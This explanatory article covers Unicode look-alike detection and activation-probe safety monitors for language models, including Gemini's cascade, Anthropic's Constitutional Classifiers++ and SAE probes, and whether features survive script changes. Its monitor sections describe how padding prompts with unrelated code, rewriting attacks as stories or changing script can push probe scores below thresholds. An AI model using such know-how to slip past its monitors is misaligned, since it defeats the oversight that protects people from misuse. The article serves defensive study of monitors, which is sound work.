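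A strict rule against mixing scripts would reject ordinary Japanese, which combines hiragana, katakana and Chinese characters. The method therefore treats some combinations, including this one, as writing systems in their own right, so a word that uses all three counts as "single-script". The term means only that at least one writing system includes every character in the word, and the Unicode Consortium admits that it is misleading.

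The 18.0 rules add Traditional Han with Latin, a writing system that includes both Chinese characters and Latin letters, to the list of combinations. The Chinese word for T-shirt, T恤, therefore now counts as single-script, though it was mixed-script under the previous edition, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025).

### Restriction levels

Script detection gives a yes-or-no answer, but applications differ in how much mixing they can allow. The Consortium therefore defines six restriction levels for names such as usernames and domain labels. Each level also accepts everything the stricter levels accept.

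| Level | What it adds | Example that first passes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Basic Latin letters, digits and symbols | map |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script or combined writing system | вода |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Chinese and its phonetic script Bopomofo | Tシャツ (Japanese for T-shirt) |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | T-शर्ट (T-shirt, partly in Devanagari) |
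| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | USB-кабель (Russian for USB cable) |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters that the application doesn't normally allow in names | "map" with a full-width a |

Chrome's rule for mixed scripts in domain names is close to level 3. Levels 3 and 4 exclude mixtures of Latin with Cyrillic or Greek because those alphabets share so many shapes. They therefore reject the ordinary Russian word USB-кабель as well as "map" with a Cyrillic а, and both first pass at level 5. A program could accept USB-кабель by splitting it at the hyphen and checking each half, but it would still reject a brand name that deliberately has a Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word.

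The levels also suit names better than prose. The Consortium's recommended set of characters for names excludes spaces, so any sentence of two or more words is classified as level 6. A developer who drops that restriction should still check free text word by word, because ordinary messages often mix scripts.

Even then, a word written entirely in look-alikes, such as сахар, passes at level 2. The Consortium offers a test that checks whether a string has a whole-script look-alike, but warns that the test will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. For domain names, it suggests taking the ending into account, much as Chrome does.

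Programming languages face the same choice of methods, because a programmer can hide a malicious change behind two names that look alike. The proposal *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* lists Java, Rust and cperl as languages that check for mixed scripts. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, were trying out a warning that compares each new name's skeleton with those of earlier names.

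### Why domain names keep look-alikes apart

The engineers who designed internationalized domain names had to decide which spellings should lead to the same site. People already expected CNN.com and cnn.com to work identically, and would expect the same of Brüder.com and brüder.com. The 2003 standard, IDNA2003, therefore had browsers run a procedure called Nameprep on a name before converting it to Punycode. Nameprep changed capitals to lowercase, applied NFKC and removed characters that are normally invisible. These steps affected roughly 4,500 characters.

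Nameprep didn't merge look-alike characters or forbid them. One reason is that two characters may look identical in one font and different in another, while a domain name has to lead to the same place in every font. Merging would also be unfair, because each pair would need a single form, and any choice would favour the users of one script. Replacing Cyrillic а with Latin a, for example, would change Russian names, and the reverse would change English ones.

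Merging would also have made names harder to read and to trust. Browsers decode the stored name to display it, so вода.com would appear with Cyrillic consonants and Latin vowels, and would fail the checks that browsers use to spot forgeries. The confusables table changes between versions, so an update could make two names with different owners identical.

The next standard, IDNA2008, replaced Nameprep and its fixed tables with rules that use characters' Unicode properties to determine which ones a name may contain. Software may convert capitals and other variants beforehand but doesn't have to. The 2010 edition of the Unicode Consortium's UTS #46 provides a common mapping for this conversion and keeps names that were valid under IDNA2003 working during the transition. For the four inputs in the character table, UTS #46 gives the same results as NFKC. The full-width letter becomes a Latin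 a and the Cyrillic letter stays Cyrillic.

UTS #46 has changed in small ways since. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #46, Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing*, which led to the 2024 version, reclassified some previously forbidden characters, so software now ignores them, converts them or, in one case, accepts them. The consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to UTS #46 or the normalization annex.

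Rodenhaeuser (2026) notes in *Transparent IDN Resolution* that standard components of Java and Python still follow IDNA2003, while other software follows IDNA2008 with UTS #46. Even two programs that follow UTS #46 can convert the same name differently if one uses older tables. Older tables convert STRAẞE.de to strasse.de, while newer ones convert it to straße.de, and the two domains can have different owners. A security check should therefore use the same conversion as the program that will open the link, or it may approve one site while the user visits another.

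### Fonts, gaps and false matches

The confusables table lists the same pairs for every font, but how similar two characters look depends on the font. The security firm Whisper took candidate pairs from the Unicode 16.0 table and drew them with fonts in three common text-drawing systems. In Whisper's *visual-confusables (v1.0)*, 2,402 pairs are confusable across the three systems, but only 400, about one in six, are confusable in all three. The Consortium drops a candidate pair only if its members are always distinct at common sizes, so the table contains many pairs that a given reader could easily tell apart.

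The confusables table also has gaps. The Consortium concentrates on characters that it recommends for use in names, and acknowledges that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need more attention. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo used a program to compare images of characters outside the table with images of Latin letters. Out of 426,509 pairs, 793 scored at least 0.7 on a measure of visual similarity. That number depends on the cut-off, and high scores don't prove that people would be fooled. But version 18.0 alone added 13,007 characters to Unicode, and the table can't include any resemblances between these and other characters until someone notices them.

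The confusables table can't record some resemblances because each entry links a single code point to another code point or to a sequence. An entry can record that m looks like rn, but not that two sequences look alike. For example, the Tamil word "shri" has two encodings that start with different letters but look exactly the same on some very common platforms.

Confusable checks also produce false matches. "Modem" and "modern" share a skeleton, so a filter that looks for one will also flag the other. The Russian word сор, which means litter, has the same skeleton as the English word "cop". If one character looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the table treats all three as alike, even when the first and third are easy to tell apart. The Unicode Consortium accepts this because a graded measure of similarity would need more data and far more computation.

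Developers who use the table often adjust it. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo quotes one such developer, whose library libu8ident checks names in C and C++ programs. The developer calls the default table "extremely buggy" and says it needs at least 7 manual exceptions for ASCII and 12 for Greek.

### Transliteration

None of these procedures connects Serbian "voda" with "вода". NFKC leaves both words unchanged. The skeleton algorithm replaces the Cyrillic о and а with Latin letters, but it doesn't turn в into v or д into d, because they don't look alike. Script detection flags neither word, since each uses only one script. A filter that looks for "voda" will therefore still miss "вода", even though the checks have worked correctly, because "вода" is neither an odd encoding nor an imitation.

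Matching the two words requires a table of sounds or spellings, which differs by language. For example, the Cyrillic letter г usually becomes g in romanized Russian and h in romanized Ukrainian.

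## How does a safety monitor read a model's internal features?

Unicode's procedures can't match "voda" with "вода", but a monitor that reads a language model's activations may treat the two spellings alike if their activations are similar. Whether it does also depends on the examples developers used to train the monitor and on how it combines thousands of activation values per token into one decision.

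### From a message to a decision

Suppose a monitor should flag any message about water, and somebody types "Boil the water first". The tokenizer splits this into four tokens, the model passes them through its layers, and the monitor copies the activations from one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, these are 3,584 numbers for each token. The invented example below uses two numbers per token.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in a token's list of activations. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. This is written w·x, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of activations. With weights of 2 and −1, the four tokens score as follows.

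| Token | Activations | Score (w·x) |
|---|---|---|
| Boil | 1, 1 | 1 |
| the | 0, 1 | −1 |
| water | 2, 0 | 4 |
| first | 1, 2 | 0 |

The simplest way to score the whole message is to average the four scores, which gives 1. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), then converts a score s into a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the monitor flags the message.

Training sets the weights, and usually a constant added to the score, so that messages labelled as being about water score high and the others score low. It doesn't change the language model itself. Training can work with few examples of the thing to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails. The AUC of their five best probes rose by 0.045 on average when the training data included 1,750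 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails.

The weights reflect whatever separated the training examples. If those examples were all in English, training did not select for weights that also work for Serbian.

### Why short passages get lost

Pooling combines the tokens' scores into a single score. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens and xⱼ the activations at token j.

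- Mean-pooled linear probe: s = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ
- Attention probe: s = Σⱼ aⱼ × (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)
- Maximum-based probe: s = maxⱼ (v·xⱼ)

A mean-pooled probe counts every token equally. An attention probe learns two lists of weights. The list v scores each token, and q sets the token's share, aⱼ, of the total. The shares add up to 1. A maximum-based probe keeps only the highest score. The versions that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini first pass the activations through a small neural network, then add up the results of several "heads", each with its own weights.

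Now suppose that "Boil the water first" opens a message of 100 tokens, and the other 96 tokens are about train times and each score −1. For the attention probe, suppose also that q·x is 3 for "water" and 0 for every other token. The table gives each score before and after the sigmoid function.

| Pooling | Four-token message | 100-token message |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 → 0.73 | −0.92 → 0.28 |
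| Attention | 3.48 → 0.97 | −0.13 → 0.47 |
| Maximum | 4.00 → 0.98 | 4.00 → 0.98 |
| Highest mean of any four tokens in a row | 1.00 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.73 |

The mean-pooled probe misses the long message because 96 irrelevant tokens dilute the signal from the four relevant ones. The attention probe narrowly misses it too. It gives "water" 87% of the weight in the short message but only 17% in the long one, because the small weights on the other 99 tokens add up. The maximum token score is the same in both messages, so a probe that uses it isn't affected by the added tokens here. But such a probe will also flag a long message if one stray token happens to score high, which becomes more likely as the message gets longer. Averaging over short windows and taking the highest average is a compromise between using the mean and using the maximum.

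Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They added enough ordinary code to requests for help with cyberattacks to bring each prompt close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They had trained all the probes in this table only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 99.13% | 0.5% |
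| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum-based | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum-based, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean of ten tokens in a row | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The 20-head probe flagged every harmful prompt, but it was useless because it also flagged most harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for their further experiments.

Pooling can make a large difference even when a probe's weights stay the same. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a mean-pooled probe at Anthropic to detect requests about biological weapons. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, a language model that needed about 0.6% as much computation as the model it guarded. They then kept the weights but took the highest value of a running average of the scores, in which each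 new token counted for half. The probe's performance then fell between those of classifiers that needed 2% and 9% as much computation as the guarded model.

Probes fail on long prompts partly because they are trained on one kind of text and used on another. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts too, it missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, though training took 22 times the resources. A change of script may also create such a mismatch. The right pooling method can keep other tokens from diluting a high score, but no pooling method will help if no token in "вода" scores high.

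### Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade

Probes make more mistakes than their developers would like, so a cascade passes the uncertain cases to a language model that reads the prompt and judges it. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the prompt passes;
- if the score is τ₂ or higher, the system treats the prompt as an attack;
- if the score is in between, a language model decides.

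With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the four-token message about water scores 0.73 under mean pooling and goes to the language model. The 100-token version scores 0.28 and passes without further review.

In the Gemini experiments, the cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models. It made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

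"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. Kramár and colleagues used the same weights to choose the threshold for each probe on its own. These weights are sensible because nearly all real traffic is innocent, but they produce thresholds that let some attacks through. On short prompts, the windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and missed 8.58% of attacks. When another model rewrote the attack requests as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them, compared with 20.65% for Flash. So a probe can miss content whose form has changed, even in a familiar script.

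These results informed the misuse probes that Google has since put into Gemini products. They don't show how well the probes work in other languages or scripts. The test data consist of ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions, single attack requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, very long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and the rewritten stories. Some of the user traffic may well have been in other languages, but the dataset descriptions don't mention any language or script, and the results aren't broken down by either.

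### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also starts with a linear probe. The probe checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It differs from the Gemini probes mainly in using activations from all the model's layers at once and in covering Claude's reply as well as the user's prompt. It produces a new score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

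Scoring every token complicates training because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with an innocent paragraph, and a simple training method would teach the probe to score that paragraph as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in training to the places where the average was highest. The probe could then give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty. After training, the probe uses a running average instead of the 16-token window to save memory.

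If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination did better in tests than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the full paper reports a fortyfold cut in computation and refusals on 0.05% of traffic. The version on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold cut and refusals on 0.036%. The paper's own comparison shows that the two abstracts describe different systems.

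| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Refused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Both abstracts measure savings against the single classifier for the whole exchange. The 5.4-fold cut in the ICLR abstract is the drop from 150 to 27.8, so that abstract describes the cascade without a probe. The fortyfold cut is the drop from 150 to 3.5, which the system with the probe achieves.

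The probe therefore saved a great deal of computation, but it didn't reduce refusals compared with the cascade it replaced. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same system, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The paper's own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% also comes from a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other rates come from the first week after each system's launch. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to try to defeat the systems found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the version with a probe, and five in about 569,000 attempts on the cascade without one. Those counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer.

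During the month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which did not check the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the stronger second stage never receives prompts that the first stage confidently scores as safe. A cascade corrects false alarms well, but it corrects misses only when the probe's score is high enough to send the prompt on. If a change of script consistently lowered the probe's scores, even a classifier that could read the script perfectly would make little difference.

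The training prompts for Anthropic's 2025 probes included versions rewritten into "diverse languages" and into ciphers. But neither the 2025 study nor *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results separately for each language.

### Monitors in 2026 system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's tests and safeguards. *Section 3*, an outsider's summary of the cybersecurity part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic monitors three categories of cyber use with probes similar to Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers with a deliberately wide safety margin. It also includes results on two multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, but these measure how well the model performs tasks in various languages, not whether a classifier catches the same request in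 each one.

Anthropic describes the safety margin as a choice of threshold in a post about the earlier Claude Fable 5. With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifier blocks more legitimate work and misses fewer harmful requests. Such a classifier could still block a harmful request if an unfamiliar spelling lowered its score modestly, but it would also cause more false alarms for everyone. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether these classifiers read activations or text.

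### Classifying features instead of activations

The Gemini and Claude probes work on raw activations. Individual numbers in these activations rarely mean anything recognisable, so it is hard to tell what such a probe has learned. An SAE probe first uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to convert the activations x into feature activations z, then scores z instead of x. All the pooling methods work as before.

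Developers often keep only some of the features. Tyagi and Heimersheim started from 16,384 and compared each one's average activation in positive and negative examples:

difference = |average in positive examples − average in negative examples|

They kept the 1,024 features with the largest differences and trained a linear probe on them.

| Feature label | Average in water messages | Average in others | Difference |
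|---|---|---|---|
| "rivers and drinking water" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| "camping equipment" | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "liquids" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the probe is limited to two features, this method selects "rivers and drinking water" and "camping equipment". The probe's output would be the same even if every feature label were wrong or missing.

A person who builds a monitor by reading labels would more likely choose the features labelled "rivers and drinking water" and "liquids", and have the monitor raise an alarm when either is active. Such a monitor needs no labelled examples, and anyone can understand what it is supposed to do, but it depends entirely on the feature labels. If the feature called "liquids" mostly responds to something else, or responds to liquids only in English, the monitor has the same fault. Evidence that labels are unreliable therefore counts directly against this kind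 of monitor, but it counts against a trained SAE probe only when somebody uses the labels to explain the probe's decisions.

There may also be no single feature that matches what the monitor is meant to detect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines a probe that predicts whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. The probe worked, but the SAE feature closest in direction to its weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Several of the closest features concerned the form of the text, with digits and capital letters on one side and fragments of multilingual or Unicode text on the other. A probe that relies on such features may respond to a change of script for reasons unrelated to the message's meaning.

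Training on SAE features doesn't prevent this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which studied classifiers for malicious prompts, found that SAE features also pick up shortcuts, meaning quirks of a dataset that happen to go with the right answer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises against making any automatic action depend directly on whether a raw SAE feature is active. It recommends using features only to select cases for closer review, and validating them again whenever developers retrain the SAE.

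### A readable rule over a few features

Some monitors select features automatically and combine them in a rule that people can read. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) treats each feature as either active or inactive and combines a handful with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). A water monitor might flag a message if either "rivers and drinking water" or "camping equipment" is active and "job interviews" is not. The program picks features by how much more often they are active in one class than in the other, and adds labels afterwards only for human readers.

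Spanioli and David compared the rules with other probes on 24 classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B. The best ordinary activation probe averaged 83.84% accuracy, and an SAE probe with access to all 16,384 features averaged 81.66%. The short rules averaged 80.49% and used an average of 3.8 features each.

The comparison favours the rules, though, because they could use all 42 layers and every token, while the other probes used one layer at the last token. When limited to the same layer and token, the rules averaged 74.02%. Being able to search the whole text for a feature helped, which is the pooling problem again. The rules did better than the SAE probe on tasks such as spotting spam, where the answer depends on which concepts appear, and worse on tasks where it depends on how two statements relate.

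Spanioli and David acknowledge that the labels are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, so a reader can misunderstand a rule that works correctly.

### Rakuten's detector of personal data

The best-documented SAE probe in commercial use belongs to Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models, helped build it and describes the work in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The probe finds names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that software can remove them before further processing. It has to work in English and Japanese.

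The messages go through Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta that is smaller than the main model and runs beside it. An SAE trained on English and Japanese text converts the activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features. A classifier then assigns each token separately to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none, so a short phone number isn't averaged with the rest of a long message.

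For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detector on invented messages and then tested it on real ones. The SAE probe lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on raw activations did. It also had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same small model, Llama, to find the personal data.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, as a text classifier for the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that developers can add new ones cheaply without disturbing the old ones, and can inspect SAE features.

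The results by language come from the invented messages. SAE probes beat activation probes on Japanese and on the mixture of languages, but not on English alone. This doesn't establish that SAE features carry over better to other scripts, because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different type of SAE, with four times as many features relative to the size of the model's activations. Japanese also differs from English in both language and script, and Goodfire reports no test of the same Japanese sentences in Latin letters.

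### Do SAE probes beat ordinary ones?

Goodfire was surprised by its own result, since most earlier work had suggested the opposite. In the main comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes did not consistently outperform probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. Newer studies mostly agree. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of when AI agents decide to use tools, raw-activation probes beat SAE probes on every reported measure of prediction, for both models tested. The study kept the SAE probes anyway because they are easier to inspect. Raw-activation probes also beat SAE probes on average in Spanioli and David's results.

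One likely reason is that an SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly, leaving a remainder called the reconstruction error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split one published probe's signal between the SAE's version of the activations and this error. Only 26% of the probe's margin, roughly how clearly it separated true statements from false ones, remained in the SAE's version. The other 74% was in the error, which an SAE probe doesn't receive. The conversion can therefore discard much of the signal, but an SAE probe for the same task wouldn't necessarily be poor, since it might learn to use other features.

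SAE features seem to help more when good training examples are lacking. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) studies detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. Giving one such detector SAE features instead of raw activations raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Goodfire's detector had a related problem because it had no real messages to learn from. Goodfire suggests several other explanations for its result, including that its SAE was smaller, that its detector judged single tokens and that a large share of the text was Japanese. Its experiments don't settle which of these matters.

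Raw activations are usually the better choice for a monitor with plenty of representative training data. A developer with many English examples and almost none in Cyrillic is closer to Goodfire's situation. SAE features might help that developer, but only if the same features are active when the script changes.

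## Do a model's internal features stay the same when the script changes?

In Serbian, most features stay the same. A sentence written in Latin letters activates many of the same SAE features in Google's Gemma models as it does in Cyrillic, especially in the larger models. In a study of Hindi, Russian and other languages, the tracked features changed almost completely when the researchers romanized the text. These results can both be true because the two studies measured different kinds of features.

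### Measuring the overlap

Researchers often compare two sets of active features by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose a Serbian sentence about water activates 15 features in Latin script and 15 in Cyrillic, with 12 in common. The two sets contain 15 + 15 − 12 = 18 different features, so the overlap is 12/18, or 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

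The score is lower than the proportion of features the two sets share. In this example, each set shares 80% of its features with the other, but the score is only 0.67. For sets of equal size, a score of 0.58 means that they share about 73% of their features, and 0.28 means about 44%.

Unrelated sentences also share some features, such as any that respond to the end of a sentence or to Serbian in general. An overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap between unrelated sentences.

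A high overlap also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. A feature still counts as active if its activation drops from 5 to 0.5, but that drop could take a monitor's score below the threshold. And a monitor that relies on a single water feature will fail if that feature is one of the three that the Cyrillic sentence doesn't activate, even though the other 12 are still active.

### The same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic

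Serbian makes a good test because a writer can use Cyrillic or Latin script for the same sentence without changing anything else. If the two versions activate similar features, the model must have learned the connection between them, because their words have different tokens.

For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne put together 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated the English sentences into Serbian Cyrillic, a fixed mapping converted the Cyrillic to Latin script, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the translations. Any clumsy wording would appear in both scripts, so it would do little harm to the comparison.

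Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded the activations of each sentence's last token at three or four layers per model. Karne then used SAEs with 65,536 features to break these activations into features, and counted every feature above a small threshold as active. The table shows the mean overlaps across all models and layers.

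| Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence in one script, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

On average, changing the script altered the active features slightly less than changing the wording did. Unrelated Serbian sentences shared almost as many features when they were in different scripts as when they were in the same one, so a shared script added little overlap by itself. They shared fewer features with English sentences, which suggests that some features respond to Serbian in either script.

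A model might produce such results if it had memorised texts that appear online in both scripts. Karne therefore compared an original in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a pairing that training data would rarely contain. The overlap was 0.47, still well above the baseline.

Model size has a large effect that the averages don't show. The last two columns of the next table average the results for both scripts, or for both directions of comparison.

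| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, both scripts | Unrelated sentences, different scripts | Sentence and paraphrase, same script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

As model size increased, the overlap for the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65 while the baseline for unrelated sentences fell, so the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.44. In the smallest model, a sentence shared hardly more features with its own Cyrillic version than with an unrelated Cyrillic sentence. Karne's claim that script matters less than wording clearly holds in models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the smallest model, changing the script made more difference than paraphrasing.

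Thirty short sentences in one language are a small sample, and Karne used only one family of models and one SAE setting. The last token of a sentence is also often a full stop, which has the same code point in both scripts. The full stop can't explain the gap, since unrelated sentences end in one too, but the overlap at the words could be lower. Karne also didn't test whether the model uses the shared features.

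Serbian may also be an unusually easy case, because models are trained on plenty of it in both scripts. *One Language, Two Scripts* describes the scripts as almost equally common, although Karne's larger Serbian study, published in June 2026, cites an estimate of roughly 70 to 30 in favour of Latin.

### Units that belong to a language

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how a change of script affects the parts of a model that respond mainly to one language. They used the word "units" for both SAE features and neurons (the individual numbers that a model computes in one part of each layer). They tested two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Gemma, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

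To find units tied to a language, they measured how often each unit was active in each language. They scaled these rates to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is a language's share. Entropy is low when one language has most of the activity and high when all languages have equal shares. Here are two invented units and three languages:

| Unit | Active on Hindi tokens | English tokens | Russian tokens | Entropy |
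|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Hindi word endings | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.64 |
| Water, in any language | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.10 |

The method selects the first unit and rejects the second. Verma and colleagues applied it to about a thousand sentences in each of several languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Japanese and Korean. They then romanized the texts with a standard Unicode tool, selected units again, and compared the two selections.

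The overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE features. The overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi, so that "pānī" (water) becomes "pani", changed most of the selected units.

These low numbers are unlikely to come from an unstable selection method that picks different units every time. In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence but kept the script, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The selection was much more sensitive to script than to word order.

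The overlap was also low in the models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, which translated romanized text well. These models could evidently understand the romanized sentences while using different language-associated units for them.

### Why both results can hold

The selection method explains most of the apparent conflict. To qualify, an SAE feature had to be active in at least 98% of the sentences in some language, and on at least 10% of that language's tokens. A feature for a topic such as water could not qualify, because no topic comes up in 98% of sentences. The features that did qualify are likely to respond to letters, frequent words and word endings, which romanization changes.

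The two measures can give very different results for the same model. In the example sentence with 15 active features in each script, 18 features are active in at least one script: 12 in both, three only in Latin and three only in Cyrillic. Karne's measure includes all 18 and gives an overlap of 0.67. If a researcher first discards the 12 shared features because they aren't tied to one form of the language, the overlap among the remaining six is zero.

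The two scores also aren't directly comparable. Karne compared the features active at the end of a single sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compared lists of units compiled from a whole collection of texts.

The second likely reason is that machine-made romanization is rarer in training data than either Serbian script. People who type Hindi in Latin letters write "pani" or "paani" and rarely "pānī". In the June paper, Karne argues that romanizing a text both changes its script and makes it less natural, so Verma and colleagues' results can't separate the two effects. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the version without accents is closer to what people type and still shared few units with native text.

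*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for the idea that frequency matters. Inaba and colleagues trained SAEs on six snapshots from the training of a bilingual Japanese and English model. In the middle of training, many features responded to only one of the languages, and features that responded to the same idea in both became common later. A model might never develop such shared features for a spelling it rarely sees, but the study didn't test this, since it examined only two languages with hundreds of billions of tokens each.

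*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that meaning survives romanization. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out what information they carry. For example, while a model translates the word for "sun", a researcher can replace the activations at that word with those from a prompt about an elephant. If the model then writes "elephant", the copied activations carried that concept.

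Saji and colleagues took activations from Hindi words in native script and from the same words in Latin letters, and copied them into a prompt that asked for an Italian translation. The probability that the model wrote the copied concept in Italian was nearly identical for both spellings. They got the same result when they averaged over several Indian languages.

The model was a version of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in which Verma and colleagues found little overlap, and both studies included Hindi. So a model can use largely separate language-associated units for two spellings and still arrive at the same concept from both. But the patching test covered only single, simple words, with worked examples in the prompt.

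Verma and colleagues' interventions are consistent with this. They took the neurons selected for native-script Hindi but not romanized Hindi and replaced their activations with average values from English text. The model switched to fluent English. When they did the same to neurons selected for both forms, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changed by only about 5%. The neurons tied to a script seem to help determine which language the model writes in.

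The important features for a monitor are those that respond to content, so Karne's measure, which includes them, is more relevant. Verma and colleagues' results point to a risk in training a monitor. If all the harmful training examples are in one script and all the harmless ones are in another, a probe could rely on script-bound units and still do well in training.

### Script in the later layers

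In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied how the difference between scripts changes across a model's layers. They took 900 pairs of native and romanized sentences, mainly in Hindi and Arabic, and averaged each sentence's activations at every layer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the scripts apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy rose from little better than chance in the early layers to nearly perfect in the later ones. The two versions' activations also became less similar with depth.

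The poor accuracy in the early layers is surprising, since the two versions enter the model as different tokens and the information must be there from the start. The low accuracy probably reflects how prominent the difference is. In Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from another developer, the classifier did well at most layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the classifier learned incidental details of its training examples. Their other two measures still showed the scripts separating mainly in Aya's later layers.

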